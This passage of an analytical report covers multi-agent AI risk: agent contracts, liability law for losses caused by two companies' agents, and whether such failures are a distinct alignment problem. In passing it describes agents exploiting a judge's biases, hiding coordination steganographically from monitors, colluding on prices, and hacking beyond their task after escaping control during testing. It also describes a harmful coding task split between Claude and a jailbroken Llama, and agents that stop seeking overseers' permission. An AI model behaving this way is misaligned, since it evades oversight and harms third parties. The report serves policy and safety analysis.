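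*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes looser contracts that accept a class of outcomes, which can include declining a request or passing it to someone else, and specify how to grade what the agent did. This avoids listing every acceptable sentence but makes grading the hard part. If a language model does the grading, the promise again holds only with some probability. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) warns that the judge and the agent may share weaknesses, and that an agent could exploit the judge's biases. Narrow promises about facts and amounts seem worth having, but they cover only part of what people mean by honesty.

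### Counterparties that don't meet the assumptions

A contract stops binding an agent once the contract's assumption fails, so it is weakest against hostile counterparties such as fraudsters, who can break the assumption deliberately. The most important promises, such as the buyer's price cap, should therefore not depend on how the other side behaves. For other promises, the owner can monitor the assumption and decide beforehand what happens if it fails, such as ending the negotiation or calling a person. ContrAgent can also withhold a message that breaks an assumption, so that the agent never reads it.

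Promises about an agent's judgement are harder to make without assumptions about other agents. An agent that asks its overseer for permission when working alone may stop asking once another agent acts, as the corrigibility result showed. A promise to ask first would then depend on an assumption about the other agent, unless software outside the model enforces the promise.

A company can test an unfamiliar agent before relying on it. Red Hat's AgentTrust reads the skills listed on an agent's card and sends the agent requests that fall within those skills, clearly outside them, or just beyond them. For example, it might ask a weather agent that offers current conditions about last winter's snowfall. Red Hat found that violations cluster around requests just beyond the listed skills.

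However, an outsider sees only an agent's replies. An agent can politely refuse a request after using tools it never declared, and only its owner's records would show this. So a company without access to those records can check a contract only against what passes between it and the owner, such as messages, payments and goods.

### Harm with every promise kept

The combined contract rules out only what the individual promises rule out together. Suppose ten sellers each promise never to charge more than $715 a server. If all ten charge $650 when competition would have brought the price down to $590, buyers pay 10% too much even though every seller has kept its promise.

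Some collective harms are easier to prevent because they come from a total. If 1,000 agents each promise to send no more than five requests a second to a system that can handle 2,000 a second, they can overload it while all keeping their promises. Lowering each agent's limit to two would prevent this. *Agent Contracts* (2026) uses a similar idea for delegation, with conservation laws that stop an agent from passing on more than its own budget. This approach requires someone with the authority to set the total and divide it up.

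High prices have no total that a contract could divide among sellers, and competing sellers who negotiated price limits with each other would risk breaking competition law. A marketplace could instead restrict behaviour that helps keep prices high, such as instantly matching a rival's price cut, as German petrol stations did after adopting pricing software. But such a rule would also slow ordinary competition, and agents might find another way to coordinate. Reid and colleagues list steganographic coordination, in which agents hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, as one way to evade monitoring. A contract that restricts only the visible content of each message wouldn't prevent this.

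## Who is liable when two companies' agents cause harm together?

If two agents cause a loss despite any behavioural contracts, the people who lose money have to rely on ordinary law, mostly contract, agency, negligence and product liability. These laws work best when one company clearly did something wrong.

Suppose the buyer in the server deal is a hosting company that stores other people's files, and it lets its agent end the lease on an old storage machine once the replacements are due. As before, the agent treats the seller's dispatch date as the arrival date, so the old machine goes back on 2 March and its owner wipes it before the new servers arrive on 6 March. The hosting company's customers lose files worth $100,000 (100 for short). Both agents worked as specified, but the customers would have kept their files if either agent had used the other's meaning of "delivery".

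The customers could try to sue five companies:

| Defendant | The case against it |
|---|---|
| **Hosting company** | Let its agent end the lease before the new servers had arrived |
| **Seller** | Gave a date without defining it |
| **Buyer's developer** | Its model didn't ask what the date meant |
| **Seller's developer** | Its model didn't explain what the date meant |
| **Marketplace** | Its order form left "delivery" undefined |

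In this case, each deployer is also the principal. If a start-up had run the agent on the hosting company's behalf, the start-up would be a sixth defendant.

### Did the two agents make a contract?

American law clearly allows software to form contracts. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract just because software made it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

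Neither statute settles what "delivery" meant. An English court dealt with a similar misunderstanding in *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), which concerned cotton due to arrive on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, each side meant a different one, and the buyer didn't have to pay. American courts usually ask whether one side knew, or should have known, what the other meant.

That question is awkward when neither side is a person. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange closed other traders' positions through trades with B2C2's program, at a fallback price about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program. They found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and ruled for B2C2. Looking at the programmer's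 knowledge works when a program follows fixed rules, but probably nobody who set up the two server agents thought about the word "delivery".

An AI agent isn't a legal agent. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of case law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

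Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute foreseeability and causation, and it can still blame another company.

Contract law would help the hosting company claim against the seller, but it would help the customers much less because they have no contract with the seller or with either developer.

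### Who was careless?

To win a negligence claim, the customers have to show that a defendant owed them reasonable care and caused their loss by failing to take it. The hosting company looks vulnerable, because "working as specified" is a poor defence if the specification let software give up a storage machine before its replacement existed.

Developers are harder to hold liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that a developer can't predict which error a model will make on a new input, and a user can't predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. They will usually not have foreseen the exact mechanism of the harm. A court can instead consider whether they could foresee a broader risk, such as agents sometimes misunderstanding each other, which they obviously could. *Acting with AI* accepts that this broader test can establish some duty of care, but argues that it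 doesn't help divide the blame among several parties.

The customers would also have to show that a careful developer would have acted differently, such as by running cross-play with rivals' models. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that skipping a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the harm, *L*. By this formula, a developer should run a cross-play test that costs 30 if it would prevent a loss of 100 that is otherwise certain to happen this year.

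A developer's defense that hardly anyone in the industry publishes such tests would probably be weak, because courts have rejected similar arguments before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, though few other owners carried them either.

American courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Wiped files might count as property damage, but paying 10% more because two sellers' agents pushed up the price would not.

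### Is either agent defective?

A company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, requires claimants to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

Article 7 comes close to describing an interaction effect. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect on it of other products that people are likely to use with it, including by connecting them. An agent built to buy things will plainly deal with sellers' agents, so a court could find it defective for not asking what a date meant, even if it had passed every test run on it alone.

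Article 11 gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This might protect a developer whose model failed only when interacting with a rival model released a year later. But the relevant period includes any time the manufacturer still controls the product, and developers usually keep control of models they rent out.

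Several other provisions suit cases with two agents. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence once a claim looks plausible. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover full compensation from either.

However, the directive protects only private individuals, so the hosting company has no claim under it. It covers lost data only if the owner didn't use the data professionally. A customer could claim for family photographs, but an architect couldn't claim for drawings. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses.

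Businesses might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents, some of which happened during testing. The Product Liability Directive offers little help with incidents during testing, since a model under test may not have reached the market.

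U.S. courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of Character.AI's app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI includes two counts of product liability and two of negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

Even if courts treat models as products, a developer could cite *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) in its defense. A sailor's family sued companies whose pumps and valves the US Navy used with other manufacturers' asbestos. California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it took a substantial part in creating the dangerous combination. Each developer could argue that its model was harmless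 until it interacted with the other one. The customers seem to have the better argument, which is that each model produced half of the conversation that caused the loss.

### Why each side caused all of the loss, and also half of it

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If the hosting company's agent had taken the date to be the dispatch date, it would have kept the old machine and there would have been no loss. Its conduct therefore caused the whole 100. The same is true of the seller's agent, so together the two sides seem to have caused 200.

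This is consistent because the but-for test only establishes whether someone's conduct was a necessary cause, not how to divide the loss. The customers still can't collect more than 100.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, does divide it. It adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds to the loss:

| Order | Buyer's side adds | Seller's side adds |
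|---|---|---|
| **Buyer first** | 0 | 100 |
| **Seller first** | 100 | 0 |
| **Average** | 50 | 50 |

The split is even because neither side could have caused any loss alone. If the seller's side alone would have cost the customers 40, it would add 100 to the loss when counted second and 40 when counted first. It would owe the average, 70, and the buyer's side would owe 30.

As a legal rule, the Shapley value has two weaknesses. It ignores fault, so a company that took every reasonable precaution pays as much as one that took none. Its result also depends on how a court counts the parties. If two deployers and two developers could each have prevented the loss, each owes 25. If the hosting company had trained its own model, there would be only three parties, each owing about 33. The seller's side would then pay 67 instead of 50 for the same accident. A court could avoid the second problem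 by first dividing the loss between the two sides.

Both methods also require someone to work out what would have happened otherwise. With language models, the result may vary each time the interaction is replayed. If investigators reran the negotiation 100 times with a different model acting for the buyer and the misunderstanding recurred 40 times, the loss probably wouldn't have happened without the original model, but nobody could be sure. The investigators would first have to identify both models and obtain the logs, which several companies may hold.

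Courts more often divide losses by comparing fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the American Law Institute's guidance, under which each party's share depends on its conduct and how closely that conduct relates to the harm. These judgements may be unstable when AI is involved. In the baseline scenario of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people assigned more causality and blame to the AI than to the human, but they blamed the human more when both had taken the same action.

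### Who ends up paying?

Suppose a court finds the two deployers and two developers equally responsible, and the seller has gone bankrupt. To keep the numbers simple, the marketplace isn't liable. Four rules then give very different results:

| Rule | Customers receive | Each developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint and several liability** | 100 | 33 |
| **Proportionate shares** | 75 | 25 |
| **Strict liability on deployers, half each** | 50 | 0 |
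| **Compulsory insurance pool** | 100 | 25 |

Under joint and several liability, the customers can collect the whole 100 from any one defendant, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. The table shows the case where the three solvent companies end up dividing the seller's share equally. If the seller could pay, each of the four would pay 25, as under proportionate shares.

If deployers are strictly liable, customers don't have to prove carelessness. Customers are also more likely to know who the deployers are than which models those companies rent. But in this case, strict liability still leaves customers with half of the loss. If the law made the deployers jointly liable, the hosting company would have to pay the full 100.

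Under the insurance pool, each company pays its premium of 25 in advance, so a later bankruptcy doesn't matter. The US nuclear industry has used a similar arrangement since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Every reactor operator must carry insurance, and under the current system they all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's policy covers.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause a harm that a court can't divide. It warns that jurors shift blame from an AI system to its user, which can reduce what the victim receives under proportionate shares. Nevada and Oregon, which generally use proportionate shares in negligence cases, already make exceptions for some environmental harms. But the proposal covers only careless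 parties, so it wouldn't help the customers if a court decided that every company had acted reasonably.

### Which rule gives a developer a reason to test?

Suppose again that one cross-play test costs 30, that either developer could run it, and that fixing the problem it reveals would prevent the year's loss of 100. The test is worth running, but with proportionate shares, a developer would spend 30 to save 25. With strict liability on deployers, the developer would save nothing directly. The hosting company would have good reason to ask its developer for a test, but it is only one of the developer's many customers.

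Under joint and several liability, the test is only just worthwhile if the seller is bankrupt, because it then saves each developer 33. The incentive would be stronger if the hosting company couldn't pay either, because each developer would then owe 50. Such cases might matter a good deal in a market where many small start-ups build on a few large developers' models.

Two developers could also split the cost of one test, paying 15 each, which would be worthwhile even if each were liable only for its proportionate share of the harm. Competition law shouldn't be a serious obstacle as long as they don't exchange prices or agree on release dates.

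An insurance pool doesn't give either developer much reason to test alone. Even if passing the test reduced a developer's premium to zero, the developer would save only 25. But the pool pays for the whole loss, so it could commission the test itself for a net gain of 70. It would also receive claims from many companies, which could help it notice that one pair of models repeatedly causes harm. It would still need the developers' permission, or a legal right, to test their models.

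A negligence rule could give developers the strongest incentive to test if courts held that careful developers test against leading rivals' models. If both deployers had acted carefully and neither developer had tested, the developers would owe 50 each. Either would therefore save money by paying for the test, though each might wait for the other to do it.

Liability could also discourage testing. A developer that finds a dangerous interaction and doesn't fix it has created evidence that it knew about the danger. If developers are liable only for ignoring problems they know about, their safest legal strategy may be not to test. A legal duty to test would remove that advantage.

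### California's suit and the bills in Congress

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI violated its Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the public shares.

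California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI and to impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged conduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

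The case won't show how to divide a loss between developers, because one company owned and ran the agents. But if the court accepts that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack, even without foreseeing each step, other developers will find it harder to use their models' unpredictability as a defense. California's argument depends heavily on earlier warning signs, though, and two developers wouldn't have had any if their models had never interacted before.

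*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. This kind of liability fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face much better than the case of the lost files, because neither server agent took any action against the hosting company's customers. They lost their files because of an ordinary order with an ambiguous date. If both developers were liable, a court would still need a rule for dividing the 100 between them.

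In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, so states could keep stronger protections. A Senate draft from September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies but overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

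Other proposals deal directly with agents. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law.

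### Can courts manage with the law they have?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, would rely mainly on judges. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), is meant to "clarify and reinforce the common law", the rules that courts develop case by case. It would also create a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI rules.

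*Operational Agency* makes a more detailed case that courts can handle these cases. Judges already deal with complicated causation in lawsuits over pollution and medicines, and they can divide liability by comparing fault. The paper proposes measuring a developer's responsibility by what its AI was like when deployed, and a user's by how the user acted given that AI. This is sensible for one model and one user, but harder to apply to the lost files, because both models might look acceptable when assessed separately.

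Shapira and colleagues describe another existing route, unjust enrichment, under which a court can take away profits that a company made unfairly at others' expense. This could suit cases where agents keep prices high and no accident has occurred. But most of the extra profit would go to the sellers, and a developer might earn only its usual fees. Shapira and colleagues also note that the law has no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents.

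Supporters of new rules worry that courts will be slow and their decisions unpredictable. *Acting with AI* warns that without a method for dividing fault, either victims will go uncompensated or developers will face liabilities they can't predict. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that a group of agents could be treated like a company, which corporate law holds liable as a single body without first dividing the blame among its employees.

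A weakness of the comparison is that a company has assets and can discipline its staff, while two agents that meet for one order have no shared funds or supervisor. A marketplace could provide both by charging its members for a compensation fund and suspending agents that cause repeated losses, but on the open web nobody would be there to collect the money.

Existing law would probably compensate many of the customers in this case, because the hosting company made a recognisable mistake and is easy to find. It is less likely to hold the developers liable, or to compensate businesses when every company acted reasonably. Courts have had little chance to fill these gaps, since no published decision appears to divide a loss between the developers of two language models.

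## Is this a distinct alignment problem or ordinary systemic risk?

A court would probably treat the loss of the hosting customers' files as another accident with several causes. Some AI safety researchers think such accidents are part of a new problem that developers can't solve by aligning each model separately. If they are right, developers need ways to train and test whole groups of agents. Others think this is a familiar problem involving new software, in which case rules, monitoring and liability could largely address it.

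Part of the dispute is about words. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "alignment" to mean that one AI acts according to its principal's values and preferences. By that definition, two well-aligned agents can still cause an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies such accidents as systemic risks, because they can happen when every system works exactly as designed. But *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) traces that term to finance, where it refers to the collapse of a whole market, and a five-day delay to forty servers is much smaller than that. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against calling every harmful outcome misalignment, because misalignment would then explain any failure and nobody could test that explanation.

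The more useful disagreement is about whether groups of agents will become safe as developers improve each model separately.

### The case for a distinct problem

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | The agents' goals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same, or nearly | Both sides want the servers to arrive on time, but their agents read the date differently |
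| **Conflict** | Partly opposed | The buyer would pay $550 and the seller would accept $450, but their agents end the talks without a deal |
| **Collusion** | Often partly opposed, but people want the agents to compete | Ten sellers' agents all hold their prices at $650 |

"Conflict" here covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another.

The survey also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may hold private information, or be unable to make promises that others can trust. They may adapt to each other in a feedback loop. Small changes in who talks to whom can alter a whole network's behaviour, and competition can favour ruthless agents. Groups can develop abilities or goals that no member has, and connections between agents give attackers new ways in.

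Hammond and colleagues leave out risks that a single AI could pose in essentially the same way. Their central claim is that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous results together. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that wouldn't spread misinformation individually but amplify a false belief as a group. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) considers the possibility that several simple systems could accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals of its own.

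Anderson argued in August 2026 that a group can lack a safety property all its members have. This applies to monitoring as well as corrigibility, since a monitor that checks one agent's records at a time can miss a harmful task split among several agents. Anderson also worries about models that behave badly only in particular situations. If many copies work in the same codebase, one unusual file could trigger bad behavior in all of them at once, even if the developer had shown that the model has no lasting hidden goal.

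*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a mathematical argument using hypothetical numbered senders and receivers. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and otherwise stops. Sender 2 and receiver 2 do the same with the number 2. All four are safe alone and in mismatched pairs, but a matching pair runs the dangerous program.

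Suppose an inspector wants to certify agents one at a time, so that two agents are safe together exactly when both have certificates. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must get certificates, and the same is true of sender 2 and receiver 1. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 both have certificates, even though together they run the dangerous program, so no such certificate can exist.

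The proof is correct, but it does not rule out cautious certification. An inspector could refuse to certify any receiver that would run the program under some circumstances. This would exclude some harmless pairs, but no certified pair would pose that danger. Regulators often accept this kind of overcaution.

Experiments have not settled the question. Großmann cites Shen and colleagues, who compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann thinks this and similar studies support the view that "alignment does not compose", but concedes that none of them shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

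### The case for ordinary systemic risk

People already rely on many systems whose parts they can't inspect. Drivers know little about oncoming drivers, so they rely on road rules, licences and insurance. Rival companies' power stations can share one grid because they follow the same technical code and an operator monitors the whole network.

The German grid had an interaction effect of its own. Germany used to require small solar installations to switch off if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz (the normal frequency is 50). This was sensible when there were few installations, but once there were a great many, a small rise in frequency on a sunny day could have switched them all off together and destabilised the European grid. Testing one installation wouldn't have revealed the problem. Starting in 2012, Germany had hundreds of thousands of installations adjusted to switch off at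 different frequencies. This required coordination, but no manufacturer had to understand another's design.

Reid and colleagues (2026) find a long-studied human counterpart for each of the strategic failures they discuss. Deceptive negotiation by agents resembles bad-faith bargaining, matched prices resemble tacit collusion, and overuse of a shared resource is the tragedy of the commons. Many ordinary controls also carry over, such as giving each agent only the permissions it needs, or preventing any agent from both proposing and approving an important action.

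Hammond and colleagues' own driving experiment fits this view fairly well. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original model. Countries solved this problem long ago by making everyone on a road follow the local rule. Hammond and colleagues report no result for two specialised models trained on the same rules, so some failures may have come from the fine-tuning itself.

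Großmann attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) the related view that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects depend on people and institutions. Großmann agrees but adds that institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create further systemic risks. The same was true of railways and electronic trading, so this point alone does not show that AI poses a distinct kind of problem.

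A better reply is that AI agents lack some features that human institutions rely on. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can act faster than a person can intervene, that thousands of copies can share one flaw, and that the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter them. Anthropic similarly argues that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. The shared flaws seem the most serious difference, because human employees don't all misunderstand the same sentence in the same way. The lack of deterrence matters less, since courts can still fine the company that deployed the agent.

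An earlier version of this debate followed a 2021 post by the researcher Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch worried that companies would deploy AIs reliable enough to serve their owners but not to sustain an economy in which people stay safe and in control. Critics replied that the companies in his scenarios accept poorly aligned AIs to gain an advantage, so better methods for aligning each AI would make those outcomes less likely. They also expected coordination between well-aligned AIs to be much like coordination between people, which would make improving human institutions more useful than most technical work on groups of AIs. Critch agreed that institutions matter but thought the critics underestimated the value of technical work on cooperation.

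The critics' reply is convincing where both principals want a deal, because a well-aligned agent should look for one, but it is less convincing for collusion, where the sellers' principals may be happy with the result.

People who disagree about whether to call this a distinct alignment problem can still recommend similar remedies. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls for safety work to move beyond aligning individual agents, but relies largely on market rules, audits, reputation and oversight. Großmann, who thinks alignment doesn't carry over to groups, also recommends monitoring, accountability and stronger institutions.

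### Does it matter who developed the models?

A third view is that the trouble comes from having many agents, so both sides are mistaken if they focus on the boundary between developers. Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that agents under one organisation's control can still misunderstand each other, reinforce each other's errors or pursue individual goals at the group's expense.

Recent incidents support this view. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that most of the dynamics in Hammond and colleagues' survey had not yet emerged. Each of the three prominent incidents since then mainly involved a single developer's models. Claude agents have also fixed prices with one another, and the largest pairing effect in Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments was between two OpenAI models.

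Franco and Gershenson's mathematics helps explain why both the number of agents and their ownership matter. Someone who can see every agent can treat the group as one larger agent. If each agent's memory can be in any of 1,000 states, two agents have a million combined states and four have a trillion, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical, whoever developed the models. But if the agents belong to different companies, each company's monitor sees only part of what the group does. Franco and Gershenson describe this as a limit on what a monitor can see, which better software for analysing one agent wouldn't remove.

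Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues on splitting a harmful task between models. A person who wants code with a security hole can give the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model and the harmful parts to a weaker model that won't refuse. Individual models produced such code less than 3% of the time, but Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, combined with a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose safeguards had been bypassed, produced it 43% of the time.

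The GTG-1002 hackers did much the same using only Claude, so this kind of attack doesn't require models from different developers. But Anthropic could in principle have connected the pieces of that attack, because they all went to its model. In the experiment with Llama, it would have seen only the harmless part. So the third view seems right about the origin of many of these failures, but it understates how much harder they are to detect and repair when the models belong to different companies.

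Using models from different developers can also be useful. Anderson recommends monitoring an agent with a model from a different family, so that the same unusual input is less likely to mislead both.

### Is it enough for every developer to train its own model well?

If Pope and Belrose are right about white-box access, each developer can make its own model behave. Suppose every developer succeeds.

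This would prevent any harm that requires at least one agent to do something clearly forbidden. Receiver 1 is dangerous only because it runs a program it should never run. If its developer trains it to refuse to run that program, whatever message arrives, sender 1 becomes harmless too, without retraining. The attack on Hugging Face was of this kind, since the agents recognised that they were breaking rules. If each of them had reliably refused to hack outside its task, the number of agents wouldn't have mattered. This is a substantial point in the optimists' favour, although no developer can yet train a model to be that reliable.

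Making each model safe on its own would not prevent harm assembled from acceptable pieces. Franco and Gershenson prove that two agents can together produce a dangerous program's result even if neither would run that program. Their construction is artificial, because the second agent's program is almost the dangerous one with its input disguised, so a sensible reviewer would probably reject it. The experiment with Claude and Llama is more worrying. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse more of the innocent requests, but honest programmers need help with those too.

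To fix miscoordination, developers need to make a shared choice. If the developers of the American and Indian driving models both learn about the failures, and each retrains its model to follow the other country's rule, the American model will pull left, the Indian one will pull right, and the ambulance will still be stuck. Either developer could have fixed this alone if the other had done nothing. They lack an agreement about who should change, and a published rule would provide one.

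Shared resources are harder, because a company that shows restraint puts itself at a disadvantage. Suppose five companies each have an agent fishing in the same lake. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each tries to take 15, only 25 remain after the first month. These double to 50, and the agents empty the lake in the second month.

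One developer could train its agent to take nothing. The other four would still take 60 tonnes, leaving 40, which doubles to 80. They would take 60 again, leaving 20, which doubles to 40, and they would empty the lake in the third month, one month later than if all five had fished. Hammond and colleagues report that in GovSim, a benchmark with similar problems, even the most advanced of 15 language models sustained the resource only 54% of the time. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint doesn't work here, because less careful agents will take what the careful ones leave, and that enforcement has to come from the rules of the shared environment.

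Preventing overfishing in the fishing example requires changes to several models, though no developer needs access to another's weights. If all five trained their own agents to take 10 tonnes, the lake would survive, but each has a reason not to unless it can be confident that the others will. White-box access would make an agreement easier to carry out, but the developers would still have to reach one.

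Collusion is different because a single developer might be able to stop it. In a market with two sellers, an agent that always undercut high prices would push them down whatever the other agent did. But the seller that deployed it would earn less, and its developer might lose a customer. Reid and colleagues therefore say that a marketplace must require controls on collusion.

Training a model to be robust can also conflict with training it to cooperate. Anderson suggests that pressure to resist exploitation by other agents could make an agent more resistant to changing its current goal, and so harder for people to correct. A developer that tested only for resistance to manipulation would count this added resistance as progress.

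### What would settle the dispute?

Little research addresses this question directly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers that engaged with both fields when discussing the idea that individually safe systems may be unsafe together, the fewest for any theme in the review.

The most informative experiment would start with models from several developers, each of which behaves well when tested separately, including against scripted counterparties that lie, threaten and give ambiguous dates. Researchers would then compare groups made up of a single model with mixed groups of the same size, given the same instructions. If nearly all the groups behaved well, that would favour the optimists. If uniform and mixed groups failed equally often, that would favour the third view. If mixed groups failed much more often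 than anyone could forecast from the separate tests, the boundary between developers would matter in its own right. About 370 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 6%, which is feasible for small groups.

Repeating such tests as models improve would also help. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, but warn that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. If all three problems declined as developers aligned each model better, there would be little need for a separate field. The case for a distinct problem would be much stronger if collusion increased even as models scored better on individual tests.

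The remedies sceptics prefer can also be tested. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that automated fines reduced collusion in simulated markets, which supports the view that ordinary regulation can work. That view would look much weaker if more capable agents learned to hide their coordination from the monitor, or caused most of the damage before anyone could respond.

Finally, marketplaces could record how companies repair the failures they find. If defining a term, capping a payment or retraining one model nearly always works, the failures are ordinary engineering problems. The clearest evidence against that would be repeated failures that stopped only after two developers made matching changes to their models.
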